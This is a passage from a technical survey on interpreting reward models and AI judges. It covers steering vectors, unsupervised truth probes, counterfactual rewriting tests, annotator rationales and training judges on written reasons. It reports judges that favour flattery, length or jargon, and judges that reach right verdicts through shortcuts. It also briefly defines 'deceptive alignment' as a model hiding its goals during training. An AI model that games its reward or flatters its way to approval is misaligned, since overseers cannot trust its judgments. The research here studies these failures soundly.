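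The team also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors for a single behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, yet they steered about equally well. Since vectors pointing in very different directions can steer the same behavior, a vector that works shouldn't be taken as the model's only representation of that behavior.

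Steering worked best when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, that the method fails when no single direction approximates the behavior well. Even when a good direction exists, the difference of means can be a poor choice because it ignores how much each entry varies. Suppose the two groups of activations differ by 1 on average in each of two independent entries, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first entry and 10 in the second. Along the difference of means, (1, 1), the group averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap almost completely. Along the first entry alone, the averages are 10 standard deviations apart.

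A researcher can check for this before steering anything. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose the signal-to-noise ratio

‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones).

Across six newer models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. To find out why, the study used artificial activations made from a known true direction plus other features acting as noise. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means lined up with the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active. However, the artificial data assumes that a true direction exists, and whether a real behavior has one is part of what we want to find out. Both this study and Braun's used multiple-choice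 questions, so they give little evidence about long answers.

A high ratio also can't show what separates the two groups. If every flattering text is longer than its partner, length is part of what separates the groups.

### Searching for truth without labels

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to label which text in each pair shows the behavior. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid such labels because they worried that human labels would be unreliable on hard questions. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its output is false.

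Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. One of the two statements is true, but they also end in different words, and that difference is the same in every pair. A plain difference of means would therefore find the words. To remove them, the team subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". A probe, here a weighted sum followed by the logistic function, then turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Training minimizes the average of

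[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one statement has probability 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
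| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained with only the consistency loss could output 0.5 for every input, and one trained with only the confidence loss could output 0 for every input. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the second row of the table gives 0.85 for yes.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

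### The most prominent difference wins

The consistency and confidence losses describe properties that truth shares with many other features. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" statement probability 1 and the "No" statement probability 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for every other question. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, but would ignore whether the statements are true.

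The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews labeled positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in a pair. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word 100% of the time. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis of the differences between activations had the same weakness in both experiments.

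It is a little surprising that subtraction didn't prevent this. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so if "Banana" only shifted both activations by the same amount, the shift would cancel. Presumably the word also changes how the model represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative". This is easy to imagine in Alice's case, since one label agrees with Alice and the other doesn't.

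Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. This is less of a problem with labeled pairs, because the researcher specifies which difference to look for. Preference labels, however, specify only which response won. The average winner-minus-loser vector, which is also a difference of means, therefore combines all the ways winners tend to differ from losers.

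### Rewriting a response and rescoring it

A researcher can test a reward model without looking inside it by editing one attribute of a response and measuring how the score changes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this for 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response, then uses them to guide a rewrite that makes the winning response worse or the losing one better. The edited response is called a *counterfactual* if it reverses the reward model's preference and a *semifactual* if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing it reverses the preference.

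The method can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. Two models with the same architecture but different training data both scored a response that withheld private information about a phone number above one that tried to find out who owned it. One model reversed this ranking when GPT-4o made the higher-scoring response less assertive or less appropriate in manner, among other edits. The other reversed it only for edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's ranking has a more trustworthy basis. Unlike the first, that model was trained on data about harmlessness. But in another comparison, about betting on dog fights, it gave the response that avoided the question a higher score after GPT-4o made that response disrespectful to the user.

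Flip rates depend on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the winner's score by 2 reverses a margin of 1 but not a margin of 3, so the same effect counts as a counterfactual in one comparison and a semifactual in the other. The change in score is more informative than the flip rate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the semifactuals also include edits that moved the score in the wrong direction.

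### Why RATE rewrites twice

The larger difficulty is that language models rarely change only what they're told to change. A model asked to make a review more negative will probably fix the spelling as well. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the response, rewriting the result back, and comparing the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so its unrequested changes affect both scores and cancel in the difference.

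A test of the idea used film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows a reward model's scores for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

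In the first row, the rewriter removed the opening vowel and the typos, then restored the vowel but not the typos. These six scores give three estimates of how much an opening vowel affects the score.

1. Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
2. Comparing each original with its rewritten version, always as vowel minus consonant, gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
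3. RATE compares the two rewritten versions. This gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05.

Only RATE's estimate comes close to the expected effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, it stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the other two estimates fell further below zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute. Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first assumption. If the rewriter adds a polite closing that raises the score by 0.5 points whenever it lengthens a response, and drops the closing whenever it shortens one, RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes those 0.5 points. An interaction violates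 the second assumption. For example, if extra length raises the scores of correct answers and lowers the scores of wrong ones, accidentally correcting an answer changes the effect of length.

For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a comparison of naturally long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long responses may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. RATE's estimate also depends on the rewriting instruction, since "length" here means whatever the rewriter adds when asked for a longer text. Useful detail and padding would probably have different effects.

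### Testing explanations in both directions

He et al. grade written explanations of why a reward model scores one response above another. They use the two edits described earlier, adding a behavior to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. An explanation passes only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They ran this test on three reward models.

| Source of the explanation | Share that passed |
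|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 35–38% |
| A model trained on the results of earlier tests | 38–48% |

Even the best explainer failed more often than it passed. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures, because the test rewrites each response only once. Suppose a behavior is worth 0.5 points and the rewriter also fixes typos worth 2. Adding the behavior raises the score by 2.5, but removing it also raises the score, by 1.5, so a correct explanation fails. An explanation that names an irrelevant behavior fails too, since both edits raise the score by 2. Requiring both edits to change the score in the expected direction therefore prevents irrelevant explanations from passing because of typo fixes, but it also rejects some correct ones.

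*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a verdict depends on style. It neutralizes the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred response, leaves the rejected one unchanged, and records how far the margin moves and whether it changes sign. Without a valid rewrite, it sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so a low score can mean either that the verdict is stable or that it couldn't be tested.

### Editing the question instead of the answer

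Researchers can also keep the response fixed and edit the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using mathematics reward models trained on correctness labels instead of preference labels. They removed the problem statement, swapped it for that of another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Removing the statement changed the scores least, while changing its numbers had a much larger effect, especially on a set of grade-school word problems.

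The team also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks. The reward models chose from 16 solutions by the larger solver, which has seven billion parameters, and from eight by the smaller one, which has one billion.

| What the reward model received | Larger solver | Smaller solver |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution only | 64.4 | 24.8 |
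| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Without the problem statement, selection kept about 80% of its benefit for the larger solver and 70% for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a text on its coherence instead of on whether it solves the problem.

That conclusion seems too strong. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and makes clear what it is solving for, so a reward model can often reconstruct the missing question. A model that can manage without an input may still use it when it's there, and the other edits suggest that the model does use the question. If a problem changes from 12 apples to 31, a solution that starts from 12 is now wrong, and a good reward model should change its score. The results rule out a model that ignores the question, but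 they fit both a model that checks solutions properly and one that only looks for matching numbers. A better test would change a number in the problem and carry the change through the solution, so that the solution stays correct.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a prompt edit to test fairness. It scores identical responses under two prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute, and a current reward model gave higher scores under the prompts that mentioned a white or male person. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the response had been written for, so it would not cancel in GRPO as a constant prompt offset would. The reward model favored responses tailored to the prompt they were scored under, so GRPO would train a language model to tailor its answers to the user's demographic group.

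### What moves the model may not move people

A successful edit is good evidence about the model that did the scoring, but not direct evidence about the people whose labels trained it. If the score drops when someone removes a list, and the rewriter's side effects cancel, then the list contributed to the score of that response. In the running example, a reward model that has learned to reward brevity and an annotator who cares about correctness both prefer A, so the original label doesn't distinguish them. After someone corrects the error in B, the model gives B the same score, while the annotator switches to B.

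Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much models' preferences differ from people's. They used RATE to make pairs in which one response was longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer than the other. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of reward models and language model judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time on structure, so people largely shared their preference for lists, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The language model judges preferred the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

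In a sample of the training data, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. Perhaps they were rewarding expertise, which often comes with technical terms. The edited pairs add the terms without adding expertise. People no longer prefer the response with jargon, but a reward model that learned to reward the terms themselves still gives it a higher score.

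Interventions inside a model also show only how it satisfied its training labels, which can differ from why anyone would have chosen the preferred responses. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) switched off groups of internal features that preference training had learned to adjust. In their smaller model, each style feature mattered nearly 37 times as much as each feature for concepts such as honesty.

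One way to use human judgments again is to look for natural pairs where style and human preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 human votes from a chatbot arena in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that follows length and formatting will get these pairs wrong. Because the responses also differ in many other ways, the votes show that style didn't decide the outcome but don't identify the actual reason.

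Even when people judge the edited pair themselves, one changed verdict is weak evidence that the edit caused the change, because annotators in the memory experiment mentioned earlier reversed 32% of their choices with no edit. A convincing test therefore needs many edited pairs and a control group that judges the original pairs twice, to check whether the edit changes more verdicts than the passage of time does. It also needs the original annotators. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study judged new pairs, so their votes are evidence of what people like them prefer, but not of why someone else chose a response in the training data.

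## Recording the comparison as a written reason

A contrast pair can test a proposed reason, but someone has to propose the reason first. The most direct way to get one is to have the judge, a person or a model, write down why one response is better. This rationale can contain details that scores and vectors don't show directly, but it can also be wrong about what decided the comparison.

### What a rationale adds to a label

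In the running example, A is correct, 100 words long and has no list, while B is wrong, 300 words long and has a list. An annotator who picked A might write:

> Response A is better because it gives the right year, while Response B gets it wrong in the second item of its list. B has more background and is easier to scan, but that doesn't make up for a wrong answer.

The difference vector, (1, −2, −1), shows that only A is correct. The rationale also shows where the error is, so a reader can check it and an editor can correct it to make a contrast pair. It records that the annotator judged the responses by accuracy on the question asked, and that B's length and list counted in its favor but did not outweigh the error.

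If the rationale is accurate, it narrows down the weights much more than the label does. With w₁, w₂ and w₃ as the weights for correctness, length and list use, the label requires only that w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ be positive. The rationale adds that all three weights are positive. This rules out a taste for short answers and a dislike of lists, either of which would explain the label just as well as a taste for correctness. The rationale also predicts the result of the second comparison in the earlier table, which the label alone does not. In that comparison, C is correct, long and has a list, while D is wrong, short and has none. C's margin is w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃, which is positive whenever all three weights are.

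The sizes of the weights remain unknown, because the annotator doesn't say how much background would make up for a wrong year.

### Annotators' reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference, described earlier for its grades, also collects a rationale with every grade. Wang and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

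For each pair, an annotator had three tasks:

1. Rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness.
2. Explain each response's helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response.
3. Grade the pair and justify the grade in 10 to 50 words.

Annotators justify the grade using a template. In the example, the justification would begin "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2" and then say that the second response gets the year wrong. The guidelines forbid lists, vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that", so an annotator who likes short answers has to justify that preference by describing the response, perhaps as concise. The guidelines also rank helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity should normally matter only to break ties. The rationales therefore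 partly reflect what annotators were told to value.

Wang and colleagues searched the rationales for keywords and found a word linked to correctness in 49.4%, one linked to coherence in 49.5% and one linked to verbosity in 31.2%. For science questions, the share with a correctness word rose to 62.4%. Nearly a third of the rationales therefore seem to mention length despite the guidelines, although some keywords, such as "detailed" and "thorough", could equally be praise for a complete answer.

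These shares also depend on how much annotators write. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference didn't limit the justification to one or two sentences. Its rationales averaged 483 characters instead of 215, and 67.7% contained a correctness word. When a short rationale leaves out a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason didn't matter.

### Why a sincere reason can be wrong

In the stocking experiment mentioned earlier, shoppers strongly favored the rightmost of four identical pairs. When Nisbett and Wilson asked them why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued in their 1977 paper that people often can't observe the process behind their own choices, so they report a plausible cause. Their explanation is correct when that cause happens to be the real one.

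A rationale can therefore contain claims that need different kinds of checking. Anyone can look up whether B gets the year wrong, but testing whether that error is why the annotator chose A requires a contrast pair. An annotator who chose A because it was short could sincerely write the same rationale, and the weights inferred from it would then have the wrong sign for length. A human rationale is good evidence of what the annotator noticed but weaker evidence of why they made the choice.

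### Training on the reason as well as the label

Developers can add rationales to training while leaving the rest of the method as it was. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For a pair with preferred response y⁺, rejected response y⁻ and rationale t, their loss is

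L = −log σ(margin) − γ log π(t | x, y⁺ preferred to y⁻).

The first term is the usual loss on the label. The second is small when the model π assigns the rationale a high probability given the prompt, both responses and the label, and γ sets the weight of this term. The formula comes from factoring the joint probability of the label and the rationale into the probability of the label times the probability of the rationale given the label.

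As written, the second term sums over every token of the rationale. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the first term is 0.69. If the model gives each token of a 60-token rationale a probability of 0.5, the second term is about 42 before multiplying by γ. Unless γ is small, the model mostly learns to reproduce the rationale's wording.

In the main experiments, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model received each label and wrote a rationale for it. Training on these rationales helped even though they were written after the fact, without access to whatever produced the label. On the Orca dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, label-only training leveled off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the model reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. In direct comparisons on two datasets, the model trained with rationales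 won more than 60% of the time.

After training on Orca with labels alone, the model's answers were more than five times as long as after training with rationales. The labels also favored brevity, since Orca's preferred responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones, but the rationales could describe conciseness as a merit.

Just and colleagues also checked whether the content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on detailed rationales shuffled among the pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original rationales. A model trained on general rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. However, general rationales, which praised qualities such as clarity, helped sooner than detailed ones, which pointed to particular parts of a response. Just and colleagues suggest that general rationales are easier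 to learn from because they repeat the same themes. If so, the model may have learned a few broad lessons about good answers, and the exact reason each response won may have mattered less.

### Writing the reason before the verdict

A *generative judge* writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can affect the verdict. Developers often train such judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes several texts about the same pair of responses, and the algorithm makes texts that end in the right verdict more likely.

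*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge first decide whether the prompt is a reasoning task or a chat. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its solution. For a chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and applies it to both responses. Before the reinforcement learning, the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 examples of such reasoning by stronger models.

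In one example, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then quotes "skin lesions" and "vision loss" from the first chatbot's list, labels them as not typical of the disease and chooses the second chatbot. A version of the judge that skipped the imitation stage chose the first chatbot, describing its list as comprehensive.

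The rubric states the standard and the weights, and the quotations identify the relevant passages in the responses. But vision problems are a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, so part of the reason is wrong even if the verdict is right. The weights may also have no effect on the verdict, since the judge receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, whether or not the verdict follows from the rubric.

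Chen and colleagues compared this training with training to output only the answer. Both used the same 32-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent on three benchmarks.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Imitated reasoning, then answer only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
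| Imitated reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Reasoning raised the average by 3.8 points, mostly because of higher scores on RMB. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reasoning version also learned from texts by stronger models and used a different training algorithm. The rubric seems to account for little of the improvement. On RewardBench, reinforcement learning without a rubric raised the original model's score from 85.8 to 89.5, and asking for rubrics or worked solutions added another 0.6.

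### Judges that did worse with reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on HelpSteer3-Preference. Their generative judge learned from the grades and helpfulness ratings, without the annotators' rationales. The judge failed when they started from Llama 3.3, so they switched to Nemotron, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from Llama 3.3 and trained to reason.

| Starting model | Output | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
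|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Score only | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Reasoning, then scores | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron, 49 billion | Reasoning, then scores | 82.7 | 75.1 |

With the same starting model, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by 6 points on RM-Bench and more than 15 on JudgeBench. The Nemotron judge did best, but without a score-only version of Nemotron, we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the written reasoning. On RM-Bench, its advantage over the score-only Llama came from mathematics (91.4 compared with 82.7) and code (75.0 compared with 66.1), while their chat scores were almost the same (73.7 and 73.6). On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, it led in all four categories, including general knowledge (71.4 compared with 63.0). Writing lets a judge work out the right answer to a mathematics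 problem, but it may help less in predicting which of two friendly answers people will like.

Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their survey. On some reasoning tasks, generative judges tend to outperform score-only models built on the same base model. Their accuracy seems to increase with the base model's reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and code.

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the company DeepSeek, writes its own principles and a critique before it scores responses. Whitehouse and colleagues list its results on PPE, a benchmark that combines human votes with pairs whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2, while DeepSeek's score-only model of the same size scored 67.5. Both models were trained on 237,000 preference pairs, and DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on more than a million examples of judging. When it wrote 32 judgments per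 pair and a second model helped combine them, its score rose to 65.2, still below the score-only model's.

### Reasoning about one response or two

Whitehouse and colleagues' own judge, J1, shows how written reasoning changes with the number of responses a judge reads at once. They built 22,000 training pairs in which the better response is known. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the user's request. For mathematics problems, the worse response has the wrong final answer. The pairwise judge reads both responses and names the better one. The single-response judge reads one response, reasons about it and writes a score from 0 to 10. It can be trained without reference scores, because the algorithm rewards it whenever the scores it gives the two responses separately put them in the right order.

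The table gives accuracy in percent on both parts of PPE, first with one written judgment and then with 32. The pairwise judge takes a majority vote over its 32 verdicts, and the single-response judge averages its 32 scores.

| Judge | Checkable answers, 1 text | Checkable answers, 32 texts | Human votes, 1 text | Human votes, 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8 billion | 59.2 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
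| Single-response, 8 billion | 53.8 | 60.7 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| Pairwise, 70 billion | 72.9 | 73.7 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Single-response, 70 billion | 65.0 | 74.8 | 50.6 | 65.1 |

With one text, the pairwise judge is much more accurate. Averaging over 32 texts closes most of the gap, and on checkable answers the larger single-response judge becomes slightly more accurate than the pairwise judge. Averaging helps partly because it reduces ties. A judge that writes scores often gives both responses the same score, which counts as an error here, but averages are rarely exactly equal.

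The table uses only one order of the responses, which overstates the pairwise judge's accuracy. If a verdict counts only when it is right in both orders, the smaller pairwise judge falls to 39.1% on checkable answers, or 43.9% when trained with a reward for consistency, while the single-response judge stays at 53.8%. Among the larger judges, the pairwise one scores 61.2% and the single-response one scores 65.0%.

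### Principles distilled from many pairs

A rationale explains one comparison. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method mentioned earlier for auditing datasets, looks for principles that explain many of them.

1. A language model reads labeled pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice.
2. A program embeds the principles and groups those with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
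4. A language model applies every remaining principle to the pairs and decides whether it favors A, favors B or doesn't apply.
5. The program ranks the principles by how many labels they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the best ones.

The label on A and B could lead the model to propose the principles "prefer the correct answer", "prefer the shorter answer" and "avoid lists". The fourth step tests these principles on other pairs. Suppose that among 100 pairs the first principle applies to 40 and is right on 34, for a net score of 28 (34 right minus 6 wrong). If the second applies to 90 and is right on 50, its net score is 10, so correctness ranks higher. Such a principle is a reason in the sense that it predicts the labels, but it no longer records where an error is or how one annotator weighed that error against other merits.

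To test the final list, the researchers compare a language model's labels for pairs with and without the principles in its prompt. They also reversed every human label, so that the model couldn't rely on its default preferences, and the principles still helped it predict the labels. The method's weakness is that it can find only reasons the language model proposes in the first step. In the comparison with sparse features described earlier, it missed visitors' dislike of refusals.

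### The cost of writing, and the way back to a number

A score-only reward model uses about as much computation as generating one token, whereas a generative judge writes hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that one written judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as one score, and voting over 32 judgments multiplies that by 32. Training on the full dataset took 3,264 hours on an eight-GPU machine for their generative judge and 30 hours for the score-only model. Wang and colleagues consider generative judges much less practical for reinforcement learning, but useful for small evaluations.

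Comparing every pair increases the amount of text a judge has to write. The smaller J1 judges settled at around 500 tokens when comparing a pair and 300 to 400 when scoring a single response. At those lengths, judging all 45 pairs among ten responses once would take about 22,500 tokens, while scoring each response would take 3,000 to 4,000.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with two different instructions, one to think and one to plan its evaluation first. Accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that the choice of instruction matters little if the judge trains with it. The wording of the rationales can still affect the results of an analysis, because the analyst has to decide whether "concise", "gets to the point" and "doesn't ramble" are one reason or three. A keyword list will miss some phrasings, and a language model will misclassify some.

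Most training algorithms need a number, so developers have to extract one from the text. The reward for Wang and colleagues' judge is

−|P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the judge's helpfulness scores for the two responses, P_r is its grade for the pair, and each G is the corresponding value from the annotators. (A large penalty applies if the text breaks the required format.) Suppose the annotators' values are 4, 2 and 2, and the judge writes 4, 3 and 3. Its reward is −2. The explanation isn't in the formula, so a judge that finds the wrong year and one that praises the font get the same reward if their numbers match.

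*Think Before You Score* (October 2026) addresses another problem in extracting numbers. Its judge for generated images writes a rubric for each case, answers yes or no on each item, summarizes the answers and gives a score. With a Bradley-Terry reward, scores for good images drifted toward the top of the scale and scores for bad ones toward the bottom, because a wider gap always earned more. The paper instead uses a reward of 1 if a score is on the correct side of the other image's average score by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. If the worse image averages 5 and the margin is 1, scores of 7 and 9 for the better image earn the same reward, so exaggerating the gap doesn't increase it.

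A written reason can itself be useful if the system learning from it can read. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier reward models for agents because they give each step only a number. An agent can learn from a low number that a step was bad, but it needs a written explanation to correct a complicated mistake in its logic.

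## When a judge picks the right response for the wrong reason

A judge that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, so it can be right by luck or by following a shortcut. In the running example, a judge that favors short answers picks A, and so does a judge that checks facts. The first judge's verdict counts toward its accuracy even if its rationale never mentions the error in B.

Suppose a judge finds the deciding difference in half of all pairs and flips a coin for the rest. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are luck. If it replaces the coin with a shortcut that picks the right response 70% of the time, it can reach the same 75% by finding the deciding difference in only one pair out of six. Nearly four fifths of its right verdicts then come from the shortcut.

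### Flawed critiques behind right verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast this with mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. On 500 problems, the models they tested almost never combined a right answer with an invalid solution. On pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, they compared each judge's critique with what the human annotators had written. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a seven-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, the rubric-writing judge described earlier.

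In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the better answer, but it says both are factually correct and praises the winner's structure. The human critique faults the losing answer for inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on a weak king. Training on verdicts alone reinforces a critique that misses these errors as much as one that catches them.

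### Matching reasons point by point

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the annotators' reasons a judge finds.

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' rationales for each of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points. It drops vague remarks and conflicting claims, and the team keeps only pairs with three to seven points.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons, then gives its verdict.
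3. Another model scores how fully the judge's reason j covers human point i, from 0 to 1. Call this score s_ij.
4. Each human point gets at most one of the judge's reasons and each reason at most one point, in whichever matching π gives the highest total.

The resulting measure, *rationale consistency*, is the average over all pairs of

(1/n) · max_π Σ s_ij,

where n is the number of human points and the sum covers the matched reasons. Without the one-to-one rule, a single broad reason could earn credit for several points.

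In one pair, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips that include the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and keep to a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred B and made four points: A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B described its ads as under 100 characters, used emoji and labeled each option, which matches none of the annotators' points. The larger o3 also chose B and matched three of the four points, missing only the hashtags.

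The best of the 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The measure also revealed a difference that accuracy didn't, since o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but had roughly half its rationale consistency.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety that term usually means a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that developers won't change them. A judge can favor responses with emoji without any such plan, so "shortcut learning" is a better description.

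### Rewarding the reason along with the verdict

To train judges, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the judge's reasons by a score for its verdict, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it's wrong. The score for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the annotators' come first. A right verdict with no matching reasons scores 0. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons. If only the judge's first and third reasons match, it scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, for a right verdict. If only its third and fourth match, it scores (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21.

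The table compares this reward with training on verdicts alone, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14 billion, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30 billion, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30 billion, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the new reward raised it to 0.37. This improvement mostly didn't carry over to creative writing, which had different annotators. There, the new reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25.

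Verdict-only training also made the rationales more one-sided. The share of reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the new reward, it was only 0.05%. The team had instructed GPT-5 to keep only faults in the lists of human points, so praise for the winner was unlikely to match anything on them. This may partly explain the low share.

### R-Align

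*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no test of the judge's reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale for each pair. It summarizes the human reviews if there are any, and otherwise explains why the labeled winner is better. A second step extracts the decisive factors from this rationale and checks whether the judge named them. *Spurious correctness* is the share of right verdicts that fail this check.

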